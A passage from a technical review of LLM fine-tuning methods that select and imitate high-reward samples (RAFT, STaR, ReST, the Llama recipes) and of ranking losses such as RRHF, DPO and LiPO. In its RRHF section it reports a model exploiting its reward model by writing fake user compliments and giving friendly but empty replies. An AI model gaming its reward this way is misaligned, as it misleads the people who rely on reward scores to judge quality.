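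RAFT saves memory but generates more text. An early version of the paper counted one unit of compute for each response generated and two for each response in a training pass. Its experiment on film reviews used global ranking, kept the top fifth of the responses and trained on them twice, which comes to 1.8 units per prompt. PPO trained four times on every response, using 9 units per prompt. By the same measure, the later version with K = 32 uses 36 units per prompt, 32 for generation and 4 for training. PPO with one response per prompt uses between 3 and 9, depending on the number of training passes. The measure exaggerates how long RAFT takes, since a processor can generate responses in much larger batches than it can train on. It also leaves out PPO's critic. Still, the early design used little compute per prompt, and the final one largely gave up that advantage.

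### The main experiment

The experiment used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two responses. It has about 112,000 training pairs. Dong and colleagues first used SFT to train LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, on the preferred responses. They then trained separate copies of that model with RAFT and PPO. On 4,608 test prompts, the mean reward was 0.772 after SFT, 2.077 after PPO and 2.294 after RAFT with K = 32.

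The zero point of these rewards is arbitrary, but the function σ converts differences between them into predicted preferences. When two responses differ by 1.522, the gap between RAFT and SFT, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring one 82% of the time. When they differ by 0.217, the gap between RAFT and PPO, it predicts only 55%.

Dong and colleagues also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a given text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. RAFT's perplexity was 4.031 and PPO's was 4.156, a difference of only 3%. RAFT's higher reward therefore did not come with worse fluency by this measure.

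Seven human judges compared responses to 100 prompts in random order, without knowing which model had written them. Against one PPO model, RAFT won 66 times, lost 14 times and tied 20 times. Against a PPO model with another setting, it won 44, lost 32 and tied 24. The first result is far beyond chance, but a split at least as uneven as 44 to 32 would occur about one time in five if the two models were equally good. The outcome therefore depended heavily on how well PPO was tuned.

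A further test added random errors to the rewards. In one version, the error had a standard deviation of 1 and was independent for every response. In another, only about a fifth of the prompts had errors, which included a shift shared by all responses to the same prompt. RAFT with K = 32 learned almost as well as it had without the errors. PPO learned more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, but Dong and colleagues ran it here without subtracting the usual constant from the rewards, which makes PPO less stable. For RAFT, a shift shared by all responses to a prompt cannot change their ranking, and an occasional wrongly chosen response is still likely to be better than the average sample.

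Ahmadian and colleagues compared RAFT with RLOO and got a less favourable result. RAFT lost much more reward than RLOO when errors in the reward had standard deviations of 3 and 5. Errors that large often change which response ranks first, and RAFT then trains on the wrong response with full weight. RLOO uses the rewards of all the samples, so one error does less damage.

### The strength of the PPO baseline

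RAFT trained all of LLaMA's weights, while PPO used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds to it a product $BA$ of two much smaller matrices. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. This saves memory, but it left PPO with far fewer trainable parameters.

Later evidence suggests that this handicap was small. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) trained a model by PPO with LoRA and measured how often its responses beat those of an OpenAI model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human judgments. The LoRA model won 47.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a published PPO model with all its weights trained. The comparison is not quite even, because the LoRA run lasted 100 steps and the other the equivalent of 40.

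*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports better-controlled tests, with a range of learning rates tried for every configuration. On mathematics problems with a verifier, LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning even when $B$ and $A$ were as small as possible. This is plausible because training receives little information relative to LoRA's size. With 10,000 problems and 32 right-or-wrong results for each, it receives at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. The argument is weaker for HH-RLHF, where each reward is a number rather than a single bit. The tests also used a policy gradient without PPO's critic.

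Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training on the same task. Dong and colleagues tried only two rates for PPO, 0.000005 and 0.00001, and chose the higher. Since they tried nothing above it, a higher rate might have worked better. They also tried two numbers of training passes and three strengths of the KL penalty, which is light tuning for an algorithm known to be sensitive to its settings. The learning rate is therefore a more convincing objection to the PPO baseline than LoRA's limited capacity.

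The learning rate also affected the comparison in the early film-review experiment. RAFT and PPO reached almost the same reward, 0.781 and 0.783, but RAFT had a lower perplexity, 10.75 instead of 12, after training at a fifth of PPO's learning rate. When Dong and colleagues trained RAFT at PPO's rate, its perplexity became worse than PPO's. They could not compare the two at the lower rate because PPO failed to converge in more than ten attempts. RAFT's ability to learn from small updates is convenient, but those updates, rather than selection itself, produced the lower perplexity.

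The first version of the paper also found no clear lead in reward for RAFT on HH-RLHF. RAFT scored 3.458 and PPO 3.448, a difference smaller than the standard deviations, which were above 0.02. RAFT's later lead of 0.217 appeared with a new reward model and a revised algorithm that sampled K responses to every prompt. With K set to 32, RAFT could choose among 32 responses per prompt, while PPO still sampled one.

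The same reward model selected RAFT's training data, supplied PPO's rewards and scored both methods on the test prompts. This doesn't obviously favour either method, but it probably exaggerates how much both improve on SFT, because training pushes each policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Human judges, who did not rely on the reward model, clearly preferred RAFT to only one of the two PPO models.

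Ahmadian and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own software. They used GPT-4 to judge whether a model's response beat a reference response from the dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and for the HH dialogues. The version of REINFORCE used here samples one response per prompt and compares its reward with a running average of past rewards.

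| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, K = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| RAFT, K = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, K = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, K = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RAFT beats PPO in every column. With Llama on the HH dialogues it leads by 31 points, but the PPO model there averaged only 16.5 tokens per response, compared with 62.4 for RAFT with K = 4. PPO had most likely settled on replies too short to be useful, so the 31-point gap mainly reflects a failed training run. On the summaries, RAFT with K = 4 leads PPO by less than six points.

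The other rows are a better test of selection against reinforcement learning. REINFORCE is within about three points of RAFT with K = 2 in every column, although it generates half as many responses. With the same number of responses as RAFT, RLOO has a higher win rate in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 9.9 points. So although RAFT's advantage over PPO in 2023 is good evidence that a simple method could replace a badly behaved one, it is poor evidence that selecting the highest-reward responses works better than a policy gradient.

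## The same procedure under other names

RAFT's loop of sampling, selecting and imitating predates RAFT, and at least four more versions of it appeared in the second half of 2023. The most important differences between the versions are whether each round of training starts from the base model or the latest one, and whether it keeps one response per prompt or every correct one.

### From board games to reasoning

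Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called the loop expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and applied it to Hex, a board game in which players try to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. A neural network, called the apprentice, proposes moves quickly. The expert is a tree search, a program that simulates thousands of continuations before it chooses a move, and the apprentice's proposals guide it towards promising ones. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself, the expert analyses positions from those games, and a new apprentice learns to predict the expert's moves. The better apprentice then makes the search stronger. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, whereas doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

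The language-model versions usually replace the search with generating K responses and scoring them. This gives a weaker expert, because a tree search evaluates intermediate positions and can find a strong move that the policy rarely proposes, while best-of-K chooses among complete responses that the policy already generates.

Anthony and colleagues also compared training a network on the expert's chosen move alone with training it on the share of simulations that the search had spent on each possible move. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally often, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games. BOND and vBoN similarly use more information than which sample won.

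*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to reasoning in text. It started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and questions that had known answers but no worked solutions. Prompted with a few worked examples, the model writes one chain of reasoning and an answer for each question, and a program keeps the responses with correct answers. When the model gets a question wrong, it tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and successful second attempts join the training set without the hint. Each round of training starts from the original GPT-J, and the resulting model answers the questions in the next round.

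On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%. GPT-J reached 60.0% when fine-tuned to give answers directly, and GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, reached 73.0% with the same kind of training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, STaR scored 10.7% and direct fine-tuning scored 5.8%. The hints added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K.

### Four versions from 2023

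*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2023) introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which goes through the loop only once. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions, sampled 100 responses to each training problem, and removed those with wrong answers or wrong arithmetic. They kept one of the remaining responses for each distinct list of equations, added the human-written solutions, and trained the original pretrained model on the combined set. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% with the human-written solutions alone to 41.7%.

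*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applies the procedure to machine translation. A reward model scores the samples, and the policy trains on every sample that scores above a threshold. Because sampling takes a lot of compute, ReST reuses the same samples for several rounds of training, each with a higher threshold and a lower learning rate. A single threshold for all prompts, like RAFT's global ranking, works only if rewards are comparable between prompts.

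In ReST's German-to-English translation experiments, selecting samples by reward raised the average reward more than adding all of them to the training data. The supervised model's average reward was 70.9 out of 100, and adding all of its samples without selection raised this to only 71.9. Fine-tuning on samples selected from one set at four rising reward thresholds raised it to 77.8, and continuing with a second set and three thresholds raised it to 83.1. The same reward model selected the samples and scored the results, but human raters also preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's.

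SuperHF stays closest to RAFT. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, sample about 16 responses, let a reward model pick the best, take one training step on it, and then sample again from the updated policy. Samples therefore have almost no time to become stale. SuperHF also treats the KL penalty differently. Whereas RAFT's penalty affects only the ranking, SuperHF puts it into the loss:

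$$-\log \pi(y^{*} \mid x) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the winning response. The penalty now acts at every step, even if all the samples have drifted far from the original model. Because the reference model comes first in the divergence, the penalty is large when the policy stops producing responses that the original model often gave. Mukobi and colleagues describe RAFT as relying on expert demonstrations, but its rounds need only prompts and a reward model, so SuperHF actually differs from RAFT in its penalty and constant resampling. They tried many training settings, and reward rose in 85.4% of SuperHF runs and 15.0% of PPO runs. This is evidence that SuperHF tolerates poor settings, but weaker evidence of how it compares with well-tuned PPO.

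Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST for tasks with a verifier and named the result ReST-EM after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure covered in a later section. They sampled 32 responses to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 to each in APPS, a set of programming tasks. They kept at most 10 correct responses per problem and trained the original PaLM 2 model on them. The largest PaLM 2 model reached 41.9% on MATH after three rounds. One round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so iteration helped a little, although single training runs can differ by chance. On APPS, a second round made the results worse, probably because the model overfitted to only 2,342 training problems.

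Singh and colleagues also tried STaR's hints, which produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had the same problem when they sampled at higher temperatures, which works for ReST-EM. Different starting models may explain the conflicting results. STaR started from GPT-J, which solved about 3% of GSM8K problems before training, and luck probably accounts for more of the correct answers from such a weak model.

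### Use in the Llama models

Meta has used this procedure to train its openly released models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model. The early versions used best-of-K selection with a reward model and no PPO. Later versions added PPO after selection. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples. The smaller models trained on its selected samples, so their training was off-policy.

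*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, the best recent model typically generated between 10 and 30 responses per prompt, and a reward model selected one. Meta then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the pretrained model on the selected responses and other data, followed by DPO. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation and performed better.

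The Llama 3 team also found that selection matters a great deal. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on programming data it had generated itself did not help and sometimes made it worse. The model's own data became useful once the team used software to check and run the code, returned any errors to the model for correction, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. Similarly, training on unselected samples in ReST produced a gain of only one point.

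Methods with the same name can select responses differently. *Llama 2* uses "rejection sampling fine-tuning" for best-of-K selection, as does *OpenRLHF* (2024), which documents a software library for this kind of training and describes its version as similar to RAFT. Yuan and colleagues use the term for keeping all distinct correct responses. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses it even when a stronger model such as GPT-4 writes the responses.

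The table compares these methods with RAFT and with the selection stage in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Method | Source of the samples | What scores them | What training keeps | Where each round starts | When new samples arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Tree search guided by the latest network | Simulated games | The search's preferred moves | From scratch | Every round |
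| STaR | Latest model, one attempt and one retry with a hint | Known answer | The correct response, if any | Base model | Every round |
| RAFT | Latest model | Reward model | Top-ranked response per prompt | Latest model | Every batch of prompts |
| RFT | SFT model, or several models | Known answer and arithmetic check | All distinct correct responses | Base model, one round only | Never |
| ReST | Latest model | Reward model | All responses above a rising threshold | Latest model | After several training stages |
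| SuperHF | Latest model | Reward model | Top-ranked response | Latest model | Every training step |
| ReST-EM | Latest model | Verifier | Up to 10 correct responses per problem | Base model | Every round |
| Llama 2 | Latest 70B model | Reward model | Top-ranked response per prompt | Base model | Every version |
| Llama 3 | Best recent model, or a specialist | Reward model | Top-ranked response per prompt | Base model | Every round |
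| DeepSeek-R1 | Model after the first reinforcement learning stage | Verifier, or a model with the reference answer | Correct and readable responses | One round only | Never |

### Restarting or continuing

The initial weights matter in practice, although in theory perfect SFT on the winners would reach the same distribution from any starting point. The selected responses mainly determine how the model behaves on prompts like those in the training set, while its behavior on other prompts depends much more on the initial weights. If every round continues from the previous model, unintended changes can build up. Restarting from the base model removes them and passes on only what the new samples contain.

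Singh and colleagues compared the two options by training a smaller PaLM 2 model on APPS. Both gave similar results on APPS, but restarting gave much better results on HumanEval, a programming test not used in training. We would expect this pattern if drift were the cause, though the evidence comes from one model and two tests.

A model restarted from the base model can lose any skill that the latest samples do not exercise. *Llama 2* reports that each new version started from the base model, and the first three versions used only samples from the version just before. The third was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta says that adding the best samples from all earlier versions solved the problem, but it gives no figures. Restarting may not have caused the problem, since models can also forget skills when training continues without a restart.

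The choice also depends on how often new samples arrive. A method that restarts from the original weights needs enough selected responses for a complete fine-tuning run, and the samples become stale during that run. SuperHF could not restart, because a model that returned to its original weights after every step would never improve.

### One winner or every correct response

Because a verifier scores all correct responses alike, a rule that keeps only one must choose among them arbitrarily. Keeping them all shows the model several ways to solve a problem, but it also gives easy problems more weight. Suppose that K is 32 and that the pass rate is 90% on an easy problem and 5% on a hard one. The average numbers of training responses would then be:

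| Rule | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct response | 28.8 | 1.6 |
| Keep at most 10 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Keep one | 1 | 0.8 |

The easy problem counts 18 times as much as the hard one if the training set includes every correct response, but only about 1.2 times as much if it includes one response per problem. Singh and colleagues introduced their limit of 10 to reduce this imbalance. The Llama 3 team had a related problem when it kept only programming responses that a model acting as judge had given full marks. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. The team recovered the loss by revising responses to the hardest prompts until they passed.

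The benefit of keeping more responses depends on how different they are. For LLaMA-7B, Yuan and colleagues collected an average of 53.3 correct responses per problem, but these contained only 5.25 distinct lists of equations. Training on all the correct responses worked about as well as training on the distinct ones, but took much longer. LLaMA-33B produced 88.7 correct responses per problem but only 2.78 distinct lists, and rejection sampling fine-tuning did not improve its accuracy, which was 54.6% before and 54.5% after.

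Combining samples from several LLaMA models gave about 13 distinct responses per problem and raised LLaMA-7B to 49.3%. Adding samples from the 33-billion-parameter model made almost no difference, which suggests that the variety of the samples mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote them. Some of the gain could still have come from imitating stronger models, since the pool included samples from 13-billion-parameter models.

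Yuan and colleagues found that better models gained less from RFT, but Singh and colleagues found that the larger PaLM 2 model gained slightly more on MATH than the smaller one, 6.34 points compared with 5.94. The results may differ because of the models that generated the samples. Yuan and colleagues sampled from models already trained on solutions to the same problems, and the largest had overfitted to them. ReST-EM takes its first samples from a model without that training. MATH is also much harder than GSM8K, which Yuan and colleagues used.

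Singh and colleagues found that, on about 5,000 MATH questions, training on one randomly chosen correct model-generated response per question worked better than training on one human-written solution. Using several responses per question and three rounds worked better still, but since both changed at once, their separate effects are unclear.

### Recipes for reasoning models

Selection plays a smaller role in training DeepSeek-R1, where it comes between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage uses GRPO, with 16 responses per question, to improve the model's reasoning. DeepSeek then samples several responses per prompt from the resulting model and keeps the correct ones, which gives about 600,000 examples. It adds about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and runs SFT on the whole set before the second stage.

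In the selection stage, DeepSeek can use criteria that were not part of the first stage's reward. It includes questions that simple rules cannot grade, and uses another model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each response with a reference answer. It also removes reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the model's output was sometimes hard to read. SFT imitates the whole response, including its style, so a correct but unreadable response would be a bad example.

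Lambert writes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B followed the same recipe. These systems use reinforcement learning for much of what Llama 2 and Llama 3 did through repeated selection.

Researchers continue to use and modify the older loop. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) treats STaR, ReST-EM and RFT as a single approach. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline but warns that STaR often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. *ReST-RL* (2025) keeps the sampling and selection but replaces imitation with GRPO. The model writes new endings for the opening parts of selected solutions, then trains on those endings. This worked better than ordinary GRPO on programming benchmarks.

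## Training on the order of the responses

RAFT does not train on the responses it discards. In April 2023, the same month RAFT came out, Yuan and colleagues released RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), which combines SFT on the best response with a ranking loss over all the responses. Several other ranking losses appeared within a year. These losses extract more information from the same samples, but they also lower the probability of some responses, which can make good responses less likely too.

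### The RRHF loss

RRHF gives each response a score, its average log-probability per token:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Dividing by $|y_i|$ corrects for length. The ranking loss then adds up every case in which a response with a lower reward has a higher score:

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

The total loss is $L_{\mathrm{rank}}$ plus the ordinary SFT loss on the response with the highest reward.

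Take three responses to one prompt:

| Response | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.2 |
| B | 1 | −0.9 |
| C | 0 | −1.5 |

Only A and B are in the wrong order. B has the lower reward but the higher score, which adds −0.9 − (−1.2) = 0.3 to the loss. C already scores below both, so its pairs add nothing and the ranking loss is 0.3. The loss gradient raises A's score and lowers B's with equal weight. C's score changes only indirectly, because all responses share the model's parameters.

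The ranking loss is zero once A's score reaches B's, so it is zero for scores of −1.04 and −1.06 just as it is for −0.5 and −3. As in RAFT, the size of the rewards makes no difference. Once the order is right, only the SFT term still separates the responses, by making A more likely.

An earlier method for summarisation required a minimum gap between scores. Yuan and colleagues dropped this requirement because they got good results without it and tuning the gap took time. They also found that multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 made the results worse.

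RRHF needs only an order, so the responses can come from anywhere, including people and other models.

### What the RRHF experiments found

The main experiments used the HH dialogues and Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt had six responses, four from Alpaca and two from the dataset. A public reward model ranked them for training and also scored the trained models:

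| Model or method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Alpaca before training | −1.18 |
| PPO | −1.03 |
| RRHF, samples from diverse beam search | −1.03 |
| RRHF, samples from top-p sampling | −0.96 |
| Best of 4 samples from Alpaca | −0.97 |

Diverse beam search looks for several likely but different responses, while top-p sampling draws tokens at random. With the top-p samples, RRHF did as well in one attempt as Alpaca did in four.

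Human judges compared 100 pairs of responses, each with one from PPO and one from RRHF with diverse beam search. They preferred RRHF in 27 cases and PPO in 25, and called the other 48 ties. This split gives no evidence of a difference, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as RRHF outperforming PPO. They also took PPO's settings from a published run on another model and did not tune them for Alpaca. Still, RRHF added only 30 lines of code to an SFT script, which made it attractive in 2023 even if it only matched an untuned PPO run.

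The ranking loss changed how the model ordered responses it had not seen. Before RRHF, Alpaca scored the human-preferred response higher in 45% of test pairs. After RRHF, it did so in 62%, compared with 68% for the reward model that ranked the training responses.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the source of the responses, and the trained model's reward stayed close to the average reward of the best response in each set:

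| Starting model and responses | Average response | Best response | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, dataset responses only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca, its own responses only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca, both | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| LLaMA, both | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca, both, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, both, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

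The RRHF paper concludes that RRHF learns to imitate best-of-K selection. The gap between the training samples' rewards and the evaluation rewards grows in the later rounds, partly because the language model had begun to exploit the reward model by continuing the dialogue past its own turn and writing a compliment from the user. The evaluation cut off these additions, but the training samples' rewards still included them.

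Exploitation was much worse when the current policy supplied new samples every 32 steps. The mean reward rose to 0.34, while the responses became friendly and empty. A KL penalty lowered the reward to −0.86 and made the text readable again, but it required keeping a reference model in memory, which RRHF was meant to avoid.

One ablation removed the ranking loss and left only SFT on the best response. The mean reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14, close to Alpaca's −1.18 before training. Three runs of RRHF with diverse beam search ranged only from −1.05 to −1.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Yuan and colleagues conclude from this that the ranking loss is necessary, and they name RAFT as the method that lacks it. Later papers that tested other ways of using the order are also relevant to this claim.

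### Losses on pairs: SLiC-HF and DPO

In May 2023, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied a similar loss to pairs consisting of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x)$$

The margin δ is the main change from RRHF. With δ = 1, the value used in the paper, the first term contributes to the loss until the preferred response is $e$ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. The second term is SFT on $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which can be a human-written response or the best sample, and the choice made little difference. The pairs come from a knockout tournament among eight samples, decided by a ranking model. Each of the seven matches supplies one pair, the winner and the loser.

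SLiC-HF compares total log-probabilities and does not correct for length. In tests on Reddit posts, its summaries averaged 38 words, compared with 24 for the SFT model it started from.

DPO derives its loss from the RLHF objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from that objective's exact solution, the exponential tilt of the reference model, and solve it for the reward:

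$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute the normalising constant $Z(x)$, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss, which uses only differences in reward, therefore cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

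Training on this loss fits a reward model and a policy at once, because the policy's scaled log-ratio serves as the reward. The gradient raises $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, with a large weight when the implicit reward is higher for $y_l$ than for $y_w$. As the reward for $y_w$ rises further above that for $y_l$, the weight shrinks but never reaches zero, whereas the RRHF ranking loss becomes zero once the pair is in the right order.

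On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. SFT on only the preferred summaries hardly improved the starting model.

### Losses on whole lists: PRO and LiPO

A ranking of eight responses contains 28 pairs, and a loss can treat them as unrelated or use the list as a whole. In Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, number the responses from best to worst and minimise

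$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\exp(p_k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} \exp(p_i)}$$

plus an SFT term on the best response. Here $p_k$ is the same length-normalised score as in RRHF. The first term of the sum contrasts the best response with all the others, the second contrasts the runner-up with those below it, and so on down the list. For the scores of A, B and C above, the loss is 1.57. If A and B exchanged scores, the order would be right and the loss would still be 1.38, so training would continue to widen the gaps.

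The full version also uses the size of the rewards. In the $k$-th term, it multiplies each lower-ranked response's score by the difference in reward between response $k$ and that response, and multiplies $p_k$ by the largest of these differences. This is meant to avoid penalising a response that is almost as good as the one above it.

Song and colleagues' ablations suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first term. On lists of three responses, dropping the later terms lowered the reward score by only 0.6 or 0.2 points out of 100, depending on which model had supplied the third response. Ignoring the reward gaps also changed little as long as the SFT term remained. Removing both the gaps and the SFT term lowered the score from 58.7 to 32.3 on the lists with a response from Alpaca.

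Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrowed a loss from web search, where programs have long learned to rank documents. Let $s_i$ be DPO's implicit reward for response $i$, $\psi_i$ a quality label between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ the response's current position when the policy ranks the list by $s$. The loss is

$$\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

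With $\Delta_{ij} = 1$, this is DPO on every pair in the list. The first factor of $\Delta_{ij}$ gives more weight to pairs that differ a lot in quality. If a list has labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, the pair made up of the top and bottom responses gets about 50 times the weight it would have with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The second factor gives more weight to the top of the list, so a pair in first and second place counts about 20 times as much as a pair in seventh and eighth with the same difference in quality.

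The LiPO experiments trained the same T5 model with different losses on the same eight samples per prompt. For Reddit posts, the ranking model that had labelled the samples rated summaries from the new LiPO loss above the reference summaries 90.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% for DPO on all pairs and 88.3% for the list loss from PRO. The difference was clearer to human raters, who chose the LiPO summary as the best of the three in 40% of cases, the DPO summary in 19% and the PRO summary in 16%.

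Liu and colleagues criticise PRO for ignoring the size of the rewards, but the full version of PRO uses the gaps between rewards. They tested a version without those gaps or the SFT term. Their result is good evidence for weighting DPO's pairs, but it does not show how LiPO compares with PRO as Song and colleagues designed it.

### Choosing the pairs: RSO

Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) changes the responses that form the pairs and leaves the loss largely alone. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that the pairs should come from the policy that DPO is trying to reach, the exponential tilt of the SFT model. To approximate it, they sample 64 responses from the SFT model and accept each with probability

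$$\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. At β = 0.5, a response one point below the maximum has a 14% chance. The program stops at eight accepted responses, and a ranking model labels pairs of them. When β is close to zero, only the highest-ranked responses survive, which is the "rejection sampling" of the Llama reports. A very large β accepts everything.

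The experiments compared three sources of pairs, all with the DPO loss. PaLM 2 judged how often each trained model beat a reference response:

| Source of pairs | Reddit summaries | HH dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs from other models | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| Samples from the SFT model | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| Samples accepted by RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% |

On the dialogues, nearly all of the improvement came from using the model's own samples. The acceptance rule added little there but mattered more on the summaries. Replacing DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss on the same log-ratios, which falls to zero at a fixed margin as in SLiC-HF, made less difference than the source of the pairs.

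The losses differ in what they use and in when they stop pushing:

| Method | Information from the ranking | Quantity compared | Training pressure ends | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Order of all pairs | Log-probability per token | When the order is right | Yes |
| SLiC-HF | Order of selected pairs | Total log-probability | At a fixed margin | Yes |
| DPO | Order of one pair | Log-ratio to the reference model | Never entirely | No |
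| PRO | Order of the full list, and reward gaps | Log-probability per token | Never entirely | Yes |
| LiPO | All pairs, with reward gaps and positions | Log-ratio to the reference model | Never entirely | No |
| RSO | Rewards select the responses, then order of pairs | Log-ratio to the reference model | Depends on the loss | No |

### Whether the ranking loss is necessary

Four of these papers also ran SFT on the best response alone, so Yuan and colleagues' claim can be checked against other data. Higher numbers are better in every row.

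| Test | SFT on the best response | Loss that uses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, HH, mean reward | −1.14 | −1.03 (RRHF) |
| Zhao and colleagues, Reddit, win rate | 65.4% | 86.2% (SLiC-HF) |
| Liu and colleagues (RSO paper), Reddit, win rate | 74.8% | 88.6% (DPO loss) |
| Liu and colleagues (RSO paper), HH, win rate | 58.2% | 85.1% (DPO loss) |
| Song and colleagues, HH with an added Alpaca response, reward score | 57.7 | 55.4 (RRHF) |
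| Song and colleagues, HH with an added ChatGPT response, reward score | 63.8 | 63.1 (RRHF) |

The SLiC-HF and RSO papers report by far the largest gains. The win rates came from the same model that had labelled the training samples, but the advantage held under a separate, larger reward model in the RSO paper, with 78% against 69% on the summaries and 59% against 40% on the dialogues. Human raters who compared four summaries of the same post chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73% of the time and the summary from SFT on winners 5% of the time. They still preferred SLiC-HF among summaries of similar length, so length does not explain the result.

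The last two rows contradict the claim for RRHF itself. Song and colleagues blame RRHF's reliance on pairs, which they say misses differences across the whole list. That explanation is doubtful, because DPO also uses pairs and beat SFT on the best response in both tests, scoring 59.3 and 64.1. RRHF's lack of a margin could be the reason instead, but none of these papers tested that.

Where the responses come from can matter more than the choice of loss function. In the RSO experiments on dialogues, DPO on human-labelled pairs from other models had a win rate of 51.6%, compared with 58.2% for SFT on the best of the model's own samples.

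As in the vBoN and BoNBoN tests, SFT had only one round on a fixed set of samples, whereas RAFT outscored PPO over repeated rounds without a ranking loss. The order of the responses is therefore very useful when the samples are fixed, but the evidence doesn't show that it is necessary. A fair test would give SFT and training with a ranking loss the same number of fresh samples over several rounds.

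### When good responses become less likely

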